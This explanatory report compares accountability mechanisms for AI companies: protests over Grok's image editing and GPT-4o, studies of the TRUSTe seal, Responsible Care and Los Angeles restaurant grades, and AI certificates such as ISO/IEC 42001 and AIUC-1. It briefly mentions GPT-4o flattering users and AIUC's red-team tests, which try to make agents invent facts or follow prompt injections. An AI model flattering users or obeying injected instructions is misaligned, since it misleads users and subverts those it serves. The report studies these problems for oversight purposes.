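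Reputation still mattered indirectly, because the public reports prompted the regulators to act. Apple and Google could also have removed the apps from their stores, as three American senators asked them to, and that threat would put pressure on a company even without a court case. These pressures arrived within about two weeks of each other, so their effects cannot be fully separated.

The victims of Grok's image editing had less power over xAI than the protesters had over OpenAI. People who missed GPT-4o could cancel their subscriptions, but a woman whose photograph a stranger had altered might never have used Grok, and xAI's customers were often the people making the images. xAI also had little reputation for safety to protect, having received a D in the AI Safety Index the month before.

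### Whether the restrictions worked

The restriction of 9 January applied to images that Grok's account posted in replies on X, but users could still alter photographs without paying by using X's "Edit image" button or Grok's own website and app.

People began testing the 14 January rules almost immediately. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the block was not yet working. TechSpot mentioned reports that it was easy to bypass. Gizmodo explained that X had different rules for users who tagged Grok's account and those who opened the Grok tab, and described the result as new layers of limited restrictions rather than a platform-wide fix.

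CBS News found in late January that X and Grok still let users digitally undress people, and *Wired* reported in June that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. These tests show that the restrictions failed in many cases, but not how many images the restrictions prevented.

The blocks in Asia brought concessions faster than Ofcom's procedure. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, once xAI had promised to remove specific tools, and Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, nine months after opening it. Its eventual ruling should be harder to evade than a promise made to end a block, because Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply. The European Union has meanwhile banned apps that make such images.

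### Forty-three disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues looked for patterns in a much larger set of disputes. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and added cases from two earlier academic studies and the news. From these 87 candidates, they kept the 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. One researcher classified every case, and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first researcher in 12 cases, mostly because they had found more evidence, and the three settled these differences together.

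The organisations tended to resist, and the study distinguishes six ways in which they did so:

- They denied responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.
- They denied or played down the harm.
- They tried to limit who could challenge them, and where.
- They defended the system as better than human judgement.
- They kept it secret, for instance by calling a formula for care budgets a trade secret.
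- They made small or slow concessions.

The last of these describes X's conduct in January fairly well. X withdrew parts of a feature one at a time and left other ways to get the same images.

The study sorts results into four kinds, and a single dispute can produce more than one.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The people affected get compensation or a corrected decision | British pupils whose exam grades an algorithm had lowered in 2020 |
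| System | The organisation changes or withdraws the AI system | An American eating disorder charity shut down its chatbot |
| Structural | Laws or wider policies change | The US Take It Down Act, against sexual deepfakes |
| Minimal or unresolved | Little changes | Clearview AI, a face recognition company, has largely avoided paying European fines |

Organisations backed down fastest when the harm was immediate, they had plainly caused it, and they had a cheap alternative. Four such disputes, including those over the exam grades and the charity's chatbot, ended in the year they began. OpenAI's two reversals fit this description, since the company only had to switch an earlier model back on each time. The Grok case met the first two conditions, but xAI could not have switched the feature off without losing something it was by then selling.

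Protest achieved much less when the harm was still in the future and the demand threatened an organisation's main business. One example in the study is the 2023 open letter asking AI developers to pause training their most powerful models. This is discouraging for anyone hoping public pressure will make companies keep promises about catastrophic risk, because there are no victims to photograph or interview before a catastrophe happens. In such cases, Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to collect evidence and win procedural rights before demanding withdrawal.

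The sample limits these findings. The researchers relied on public sources, so they could not include complaints that companies settled quietly. Part of the pool of cases came from research on institutions that had decided to abandon an algorithm, which favours disputes that the challengers won. The researchers also chose cases for variety and stopped when new ones added no new patterns, so the proportion of successes in the sample does not show how often protest succeeds.

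Many of the 43 disputes concern welfare agencies, police forces and schools that used an algorithm, and these bodies answer to courts and voters in ways that an AI developer doesn't. The rule that excluded general online discussion would probably also have excluded the April 2025 complaints about GPT-4o's flattery, which had no organiser or formal demand. OpenAI responded to those complaints within days.

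## What seals and grades achieved in other industries

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the complaints about GPT-4o, and the lack of a comparison also weakens the evidence on AI pledges and scorecards. Researchers have better evidence on three older schemes: a privacy seal for websites, the chemical industry's code of conduct and hygiene grades for restaurants. They could compare businesses or places inside each scheme with many others outside it.

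### TRUSTe, a seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites from the late 1990s, and its successor now sells a certificate for AI. The companies that founded TRUSTe preferred private certification to regulation by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. A site paid up to $7,999 a year to show the seal, often on its registration or checkout page. The site had to disclose how it collected and used personal data and let TRUSTe handle complaints. But TRUSTe relied mainly on the site's own account of its practices.

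Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether certified sites were safer than others. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems entered a new email address in every form they found on a website and counted the messages that followed. They also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched SiteAdvisor's ratings with the member lists of TRUSTe and a rival seal, BBBOnLine, for about half a million popular sites.

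| Sites | Number | Judged untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a customer who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less on seeing the seal. This is adverse selection, as in the earlier example of a lax audit that only the careless developer finds worth paying for.

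The gap remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. So it did not come from TRUSTe's members being commercial sites with more ways to fail a test.

The share of untrustworthy sites among those with TRUSTe's seal seems to have grown. By SiteAdvisor's later ratings, none of the 28 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had no ratings from those years and assumed that the sites' behavior had not changed. If that is roughly right, trustworthy early members gave the seal a good reputation, and less trustworthy sites later paid to benefit from it.

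TRUSTe had little reason to reject websites, because it earned a fee only for those it certified. It revoked two certifications in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints from users and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

BBBOnLine charged nearly as much, up to $7,000 a year, so fees alone cannot explain TRUSTe's result. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles consumer complaints, and to have a satisfactory record there. Industry sources credited this closer examination for its better members. However, the evidence that they were better than average is weak, because the difference is not statistically significant and the estimate for sites with forms or downloads is that members were worse than average. BBBOnLine also issued only 631 certificates, built up a backlog and eventually closed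 the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. It added that two of the four offenders Edelman had named were no longer in the programme and that a database error had kept a third on its list. The privacy objection is serious, because TRUSTe's rules did not restrict junk mail or unwanted software. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still comply. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that users took the seal as a general sign of good practice. Both can be right, in which case TRUSTe certified something narrower than visitors to certified sites believed.

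TRUSTe did not always carry out even its own checks. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that the company had skipped its members' yearly recertification more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, while its website said every member was recertified each year. Associated Press' *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* (2014) reports the company's response that it had reviewed "the vast majority" every other year. A government agency, rather than disappointed customers, made the company pay. It settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each skipped check.

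### Responsible Care, before and after outside checks

American chemical companies created Responsible Care in 1989 to repair their shared reputation. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

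The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

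King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using the emissions reports that American factories must file by law. They covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. So were large companies and those with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad image. From 1990 to 1996, members improved their emissions relative to comparable plants more slowly than non-members did. A second analysis, which went back to 1987, before the programme existed, found that the yearly rate of improvement after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members.

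King and Lenox suspect that membership let some companies under pressure point to the programme instead of cutting their emissions. Outsiders could not easily tell these companies from members that were making an effort.

The evidence that members did worse is less firm than the evidence that they did no better. In a version of the analysis that controls for lasting differences between companies, the gap is not statistically significant. But that version relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it is a weak test in either direction. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. And the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members, who then cleaned up, a benefit that would make members look worse by comparison. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

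King and Lenox concluded that such a programme needs informed outsiders who can punish members. They contrasted it with the American nuclear industry's self-regulator, which was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The self-regulator had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

From 2005 the chemical association did require every member to hold a certificate from an outside body. In 2002, Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* had quoted the industry's announcement that a new management system would replace the old codes and that a security programme would include outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King notes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

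This was an unusually good test of what certification adds, because the programme and most of its members stayed the same. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and accounted for companies choosing whether to join. On average, they found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. An early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) had reported a decline, so the result may depend on the method. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either. That study measured the effect of adding certification, so it doesn't show whether the programme as a whole made plants safer.

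One likely reason is that a company can run an orderly management system without emitting less. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still requires the audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counts nearly 1,200 audited facilities and reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. It gives no figure for companies outside the programme, so the programme may not have caused the fall.

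### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors already visited each restaurant about twice a year at random. Now they left a card for the window, marked A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, B for 80 to 89, C for 70 to 79, or with the score itself if it was below 70.

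Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined records of every inspection from 1996 to 1998, the restaurants' quarterly revenue from sales tax data, and hospital admissions across California.

The average score rose from about 75 to about 90, but most of the rise was not due to the cards. The county had changed its scoring method in July 1997, which added about 8 points. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points to the cards where display was compulsory and 3.3 points where it was voluntary. Display was voluntary for a time in cities that adopted the rule late, and many restaurants there probably expected it to become compulsory soon.

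Customers also responded to the grade cards. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by 1% at C-grade ones. An A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant. Where display was voluntary, the effect on revenue did not differ significantly between grades. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers assumed a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet, which let restaurants hide a B.

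The cards also put pressure on inspectors. After their introduction, many restaurants scored exactly 90, which suggests that inspectors overlooked a violation or two to spare them a B. Higher scores could therefore reflect more lenient inspectors rather than cleaner kitchens. To check, Jin and Leslie used the hospital records and found that compulsory cards had reduced admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

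The finding on Los Angeles's restaurant grade cards became one of the most influential on public grading. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and *Full Disclosure*, a study of eighteen disclosure policies, uses the Los Angeles cards as its model case.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced Jin and Leslie's 20% result from the same kind of data, then showed that it does not hold up. Jin and Leslie's hospital records started in 1995, whereas Ho and colleagues went back to 1983 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report. The expanded data showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, centred on Southern California, which peaked around 1994. Its main source seems to have been a single egg ranch. The disease was already declining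 when the grade cards were introduced, and it declined across the region.

Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, is the clearest comparison:

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1997 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grades from January 1998) | 20.0 | 16.1 | −19.5% |
| Orange County (no grades) | 20.3 | 12.0 | −40.8% |

Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if its counties had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated drop in admissions was about a quarter, much the same as for Los Angeles.

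In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They conceded that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits might have spread to neighbouring counties. That explanation requires ungraded restaurants to have improved about as much as graded ones. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) responded in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding two more years of earlier data makes the effect disappear.

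Ho and colleagues make the stronger case. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the cards still seem to have influenced where customers ate and given restaurants a reason to want an A. But the hospital records were the main evidence that kitchens had become cleaner, and without them it is hard to say how much of the rise in scores reflected real improvement. Other cities have had trouble with grading as well. *Fudging the Nudge*, an analysis of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found problems in how authorities design and apply it.

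### Why the restaurant grades did more

| | TRUSTe | Responsible Care | Los Angeles grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid the checker | The certified sites | Companies checked themselves until 2005 | The county ran the inspections |
| Losing the mark | Two revocations in ten years | No expulsions in the first decade | A new grade at each inspection |
| Shown where people choose | Yes, on the site | No | Yes, in the window |
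| Worst performers included | Only if they applied | Only if they joined | Yes, where display was compulsory |
| Measured result | Members worse than average | Emissions fell no faster than elsewhere | Higher scores, more revenue for an A, health effect doubtful |

Three schemes cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because the Los Angeles grades met all four and the other two met one at most. Smaller comparisons still help. BBBOnLine took its members' money and avoided TRUSTe's result, so a paid checker can be strict if it looks closely at applicants. County inspectors took no fee for routine visits but were still lenient when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A.

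Where a grade appears affects how people respond to it. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in which the review site Yelp showed San Francisco's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Customers' intention to buy from low scorers fell by 12% relative to higher scorers, and by a further 9% when Yelp displayed a warning. But a prominent mark does harm if the check behind it is poor. TRUSTe's seal also appeared where people were choosing, and it probably steered them towards worse sites.

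Compulsory participation matters because businesses with poor results tend not to publish them. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that after Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary restaurant hygiene grades in 2011, only 58% of inspections led to a grade being posted online.

### How far this carries over to AI

The AI Safety Index already grades the worst performers, with or without their cooperation. The developers do not pay for it, and their grades can fall in any new edition. But the index relies heavily on what companies publish, whereas a Los Angeles county inspector could walk into any kitchen. The evaluators with the best access, such as METR's team at Anthropic, have it because the developer invited them. Only a law could give an outsider both the access and the independence of a county inspector.

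Certificates for AI developers are closer to TRUSTe's seal, because a company applies for one and pays for it. BBBOnLine's careful checking did not scale to thousands of websites, but its experience is mildly encouraging for AI. Only a dozen or so companies build frontier models, so a certifier could spend months on each. However, a certifier with ten clients would be very reluctant to lose one.

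An app store or cloud marketplace could easily show a safety grade beside each model. Whether customers would act on it depends on who is at risk. A diner who picks an A-grade restaurant protects their own health, and a business that picks a model less likely to cheat on tasks also protects itself. But a customer who avoids a careless developer is no safer from a cyberattack that somebody else carries out with that developer's model. The chemical industry is a better comparison for dangers of that kind, because a chemical plant puts its neighbours at risk rather than its customers. It is also the industry where a voluntary programme did least to distinguish its members.

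Restaurant inspectors also have an easier job than AI evaluators, who have no agreed list of violations comparable to the rules on what temperature food should be kept at.

Finally, it would be much harder to tell whether an AI scheme had worked. Edelman had half a million websites to compare. King and Lenox had thousands of plants that were legally required to report their emissions, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. With a dozen frontier developers, researchers would have few companies to compare even if incident reports were compulsory, and the worst harms may be too rare to count. Food poisoning is common and California's hospitals recorded it for decades, yet 16 years passed before anyone published evidence that an outbreak linked to eggs could explain the apparent success of the restaurant grades.

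## Certificates for AI companies: ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and Fairly Trained

Certificates for AI companies cover different things. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI work, AIUC-1 covers the behaviour of a particular AI agent, and Fairly Trained's certificate covers the origin of the training data. A company that holds all three could still release a dangerous model.

### Auditing how a company manages AI

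ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a standard for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation directs its work. A company that trains models can apply for certification, and so can a bank that only uses them. The process has several steps:

1. The company sets the scope by writing down which products, teams and sites the certificate will cover. It also goes through the 38 controls listed in the standard and justifies leaving any of them out.
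2. It picks a certifier. startiso's *Module 5*, a training guide for applicants, recommends asking three to five certifiers for proposals and comparing their prices, audit days and accreditation.
3. The auditors review documents such as the AI policy, the risk assessments and the results of internal audits, and decide whether the company is ready for the main audit.
4. The main audit typically follows one to three months later. The auditors interview staff and examine samples of records, on site or remotely, to see whether people follow the procedures. The company has to deal with any serious failure before it gets the certificate.
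5. The auditors return at least once a year to check part of the system.
6. The certificate expires after three years unless the company passes another full audit.

National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check certifiers by reviewing their work and watching some of their audits. The American auditing firm Schellman (2026) describes itself as the first certifier that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. An accredited certifier is not allowed to help a company build a management system that it will later audit.

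The company still chooses and pays its auditor, and a certifier can charge less by offering fewer audit days. Accreditation limits this competition because accredited certifiers, unlike unaccredited ones, have to follow rules for calculating how long an audit should take.

Several large companies hold the certificate, with different scopes. Amazon's cloud division announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its management system. In March 2025 Microsoft announced a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. For a customer who uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's certificate is evidence of how Amazon runs the service, but not of how Anthropic trained the model.

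### What a certified company could still release

Suppose a certified developer finds in its tests that a new model gives untrained people real help with a dangerous pathogen. Under the standard, the developer has to assess this risk, consider the effects on society, choose safeguards and get a manager to accept the remaining risk. The developer adds a filter that stops nine out of ten dangerous requests. The criteria its managers wrote treat a risk as acceptable if a rival's model already poses a similar one, so the manager signs and the company releases the model.

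The auditors who visit the following spring find the assessment, the signature and the monitoring plan in order. They would object if nobody had assessed the risk, or if the filter described in the documents did not exist. They could not object to the filter letting through one dangerous request in ten, because the standard leaves the acceptable level of risk to the company. The criterion in this example is plausible, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published frameworks under which they may loosen their own safeguards in response to what rivals do.

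A company can also follow its regular procedure and make a bad release, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that flattered users, and a certified company could have made the same decision. The standard would have mattered more afterwards, because it requires a company to find the cause of a failure and correct its procedures, whether or not users complain.

A management system is still useful, because a company that has decided who is responsible for each risk is less likely to overlook one, and its records may later help a court or regulator. But certified management systems had no discernible effect on emissions in the chemical industry, which suggests that the benefits for AI companies will be modest.

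### Testing an agent every three months

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up with founders from Anthropic and elsewhere, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against both standards, ISO 42001 covers organisation-level governance, whereas AIUC-1 covers individual agents.

The applicant chooses which of its agents to submit, typically starting with the riskiest, and the process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped to develop AIUC-1. An auditing firm reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs. Meanwhile, AIUC tries to make the agent misbehave, using thousands of scenarios modelled on real incidents. It ran more than 5,000 for the voice company ElevenLabs, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind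 AI Agent insurance* (2026), including attempts to make the agent invent facts or follow hidden instructions (prompt injection).

AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the audit is annual. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, outsiders must test the agent at least every three months for problems including angry or offensive answers, high-risk advice, bias, deception and answers outside its purpose. The company being certified must also have a system that flags high-risk answers to a human reviewer.

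Frequent testing has an advantage over a yearly document review, because developers replace models every few months, and each replacement can change an agent overnight. But the number of tests is less reassuring than it sounds. If an agent passed 5,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its true failure rate on such tests could still be as high as 0.06%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail 600 times in a million conversations. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because most real customers are easier to handle than AIUC's scenarios, but attackers may think of methods that AIUC has not tried.

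Several firms announced certificates in 2025 and 2026:

- Intercom, which sells customer-service software, was one of the earliest holders.
- ElevenLabs followed by February 2026.
- Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, announced its certificate in May. It already held ISO 42001 certification and a SOC 2 report, the usual American attestation for the security of customer data.
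- KPMG presented itself as the first of the Big Four accounting firms with a certified AI capability.
- BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, announced its certificate in November, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026).

None of them develops frontier models. The certificate also seems to have confirmed existing practice more than it changed anything, at least by Fieldguide's account. The company's chief technology officer said it had built its agents with human oversight and guardrails "from the start". Some companies may have made improvements that they do not mention, since a seller is unlikely to advertise that its product was unsafe before the audit. The process includes a step in which applicants close the gaps found at the beginning.

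### One company in every role

AIUC works with the applicant during that step, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. AIUC therefore helps companies prepare for a certificate that it awards, which accredited ISO certifiers are not allowed to do.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Applicants also choose the auditing firm, so auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient.

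AIUC does some checking of the auditors it accredits. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026 and then had to audit Cresta, a customer-service company, while AIUC watched. But AIUC has a stake in the success of AIUC-1, and ANAB has no comparable stake in ISO 42001.

AIUC's certification may come under outside authority. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA governs SOC 2 and has the standing to set rules that AIUC could not change alone. In November, though, Sensiba still described AIUC as both the tester and the accrediting body.

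Zeltser also criticises the scope of AIUC-1. It does not define an AI agent, so the company decides what to submit and where the agent's boundaries lie. A certificate for "the agent", with no list of tools, model versions and data sources, may not cover the product a customer uses. Companies can meet some requirements on safety and social effects with documents alone. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to check whether the seller also holds ISO 42001, since each certificate leaves out what the other covers.

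### Why an insurer has a reason to check

TRUSTe lost nothing when a site with its seal misused people's data, whereas an insurer pays when a customer it has approved causes harm. AIUC's founders cite this difference in answer to their critics. The insurance described in Insurance Journal (2025) covers both the sellers of AI agents and their customers. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that the company would track where agents go wrong and that insurers can often enforce precautions.

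A hypothetical insurance policy costs $80,000 a year and pays $5 million if an agent fails badly. A careful company's agent has a 1% chance of such a failure each year, and a careless company's has a 4% chance. The insurer can expect to pay out $50,000 a year on the careful company and gain $30,000, but to pay out $200,000 on the careless one and lose $120,000. It therefore has an incentive to buy a $10,000 test that reliably tells them apart if more than one in twelve applicants is careless.

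The argument applies to whoever pays the claims, which may not be AIUC. According to AIUC's announcement about ElevenLabs, the first company to take out a policy, "leading insurers" offered the cover. If AIUC earned a 15% commission as an intermediary, it would make $12,000 on either company. It would still have a reason to be strict, because insurers that lost money on its customers would stop working with it, but that incentive is weaker and takes effect more slowly than having to pay the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* treats the certificate and the insurance as two separate businesses, and a company can buy the certificate without the insurance, in which case no insurer has money at stake.

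An insurer also has no reason to test for harm that its policy does not cover. AIUC's example of an insurable event is an agent giving a customer wrong information. The worst dangers of frontier models would mostly hurt people who are not parties to the contract, and no insurer could pay for a large catastrophe. Insurance therefore gives more reason to test a customer-service agent than to test the model it runs on.

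### Certifying where the data came from

Fairly Trained is a non-profit organisation that the composer Ed Newton-Rex founded in January 2024. He had resigned from the AI company Stability AI because it trained models on copyrighted work without permission. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires that all of a model's training data fall into one of four groups:

- data that a rights holder supplied under contract for training;
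- data under an open licence that suits the use;
- data in the public domain worldwide;
- data that the developer fully owns.

The developer must also check thoroughly what rights its data suppliers hold, and keep records of the data in each training run. A licence from a record label or picture library counts as consent, so individual musicians and photographers may have had no say. The same rules apply to any outside model that the developer builds on or uses to generate artificial training data. A company that builds its product on a frontier model therefore cannot qualify unless that model would also qualify.

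These requirements are much clearer than those of ISO 42001, because a data set either meets them or does not. Honest compliance is also a good signal in the economist's sense, because it costs far less for a company that has always licensed its data than for one that copied the web, which would have to discard its models and train new ones. The highest fee, for companies with more than $10 million in revenue, is $500 to apply and $6,000 a year.

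The weak point of Fairly Trained's certification is that it relies on applicants' written descriptions of their data. Fairly Trained reviews each description, asks further questions if necessary and repeats the evaluation every year, but a company willing to lie could still pass, as with TRUSTe's seal. Such a company would take a greater risk than TRUSTe's members did, because a copyright lawsuit can force it to hand over its records.

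Nine companies held the Fairly Trained certificate at its launch, and most of them made music. The first language model to be certified, in March 2024, came from 273 Ventures, a small company that had built its data set largely from legal and official documents. No large developer is known to have applied or to have changed its data to qualify. Most of the early holders probably had licensed data already, since customers who use generated music in films or advertisements need to be sure of the rights.

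Copyright law has put far more pressure on large developers than certification has. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about 230,000 times Fairly Trained's highest first-year price, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A large developer that expects courts to accept training on lawfully obtained books as fair use has little reason to give up that data for a certificate.

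### Ten instruments compared

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ISO 42001 with nine other instruments, including the EU's AI Act, a safety benchmark, guidance from UNESCO and the OECD, and Microsoft's tools for responsible AI. Using published documents, they rated each instrument strong, partial or none on several dimensions. The paper refers to eight dimensions, but its table has seven. The ratings for ISO 42001 and the two most similar certificates or labels are as follows.

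| Dimension | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd | Digital Trust Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | None | Partial | Partial |
| Measurement | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Assurance | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Lifecycle coverage | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Market signalling | None | Partial | Strong |
| Credibility | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Legitimacy | Partial | Partial | Partial |

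Eight of the ten instruments got "strong" for credibility, but none did for impact, because none requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. For market signalling, six got "none" and only the Digital Trust Label, which the Swiss Digital Initiative developed for consumers, got "strong". The paper describes the label's value in procurement as documented but gives no figures for its use.

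These ratings depend on what the researchers wanted to find. Their paper, published by the Digital Trust Council, argues for a new kind of certificate that would require evidence of benefit, and every existing certificate falls short by that measure. A buyer worried about accidents may not care whether a product improves society. The low rating of ISO 42001 as a market signal is also debatable. Large companies advertise the certificate, and the paper's example of a successful signal, SOC 2, examines an organisation's controls as ISO 42001 does.

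IEEE, an engineers' association, assesses AI systems on accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias under its CertifAIEd scheme. It also offers courses based on the scheme and now sells a certificate for individual professionals, with extra digital badges for particular fields. These badges are evidence of what a person has studied, but an employer could easily present them as evidence about a product.

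TRUSTe's successor, TrustArc, now also offers a responsible-AI certificate. Edelman found that TRUSTe's privacy seal attracted worse websites than average. The new certificate may not do the same, but buyers have good reason to ask how TrustArc verifies what applicants tell it.

### Whether a label creates trust

Even a certificate backed by a perfect audit would fail if buyers misread or ignored it. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about a label that graded two image-recognition models on accuracy, energy use, speed and robustness. The label was modelled on the EU's energy label for household appliances, and one participant said it made him feel he was shopping for a washing machine.

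They liked how quickly they could compare the two models, and made more than 50 remarks about how useful it was for making decisions. They also misunderstood it. One person thought "robustness", which here meant resistance to manipulated images, meant that the model rarely invents facts. Several could not tell how the separate results produced the overall grade.

Most comments on trust in the label were favourable, and participants cared a good deal about who issued it. One would have found a university's stamp more convincing. Many wanted a central, official and independent authority but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried that an authority could take bribes or that companies could trick it, as one participant said had happened with organic food. Others preferred to test a model themselves.

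The study is useful for the reasons participants gave, but it cannot show how often labels work. The 16 participants had answered a public call, 14 were men, and five had previously worked with one of the researchers. The researchers did not measure participants' trust with and without a label. Fischer and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which AI labels raised trust and another in which they made no measurable difference. One proposed explanation is that a label helps most when people consider a system moderately trustworthy, and does little when they already trust or distrust it strongly. If so, certificates would do more for a little-known start-up than for OpenAI.

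The interviews also suggest that people pay more attention to whatever a label includes. Participants rarely brought up energy use when they talked about their work in general, but after seeing it on the label, they mentioned it as often as accuracy. A certificate that left out dangerous abilities could therefore draw buyers' attention away from them.

### Assurance levels for frontier developers

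Frontier developers need audits that cover the decisions ISO 42001 leaves to management. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants outsiders to use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies rather than how safe the company is.

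At the first level, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and see some non-public information, which roughly matches the best outside testing at the time of the proposal. At higher levels they see more, stay longer, look at the whole organisation and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth level they check continuously, using methods meant to withstand a company trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues consider this level strong enough to support an international treaty. They recommend the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

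Such a scale would make the phrase "independently audited" much more informative. Today, a company whose auditors spent a week reading its documents can use the phrase, and so can Anthropic, where METR's staff work almost as employees. Under the proposal, each would have to say which level its audit reached.

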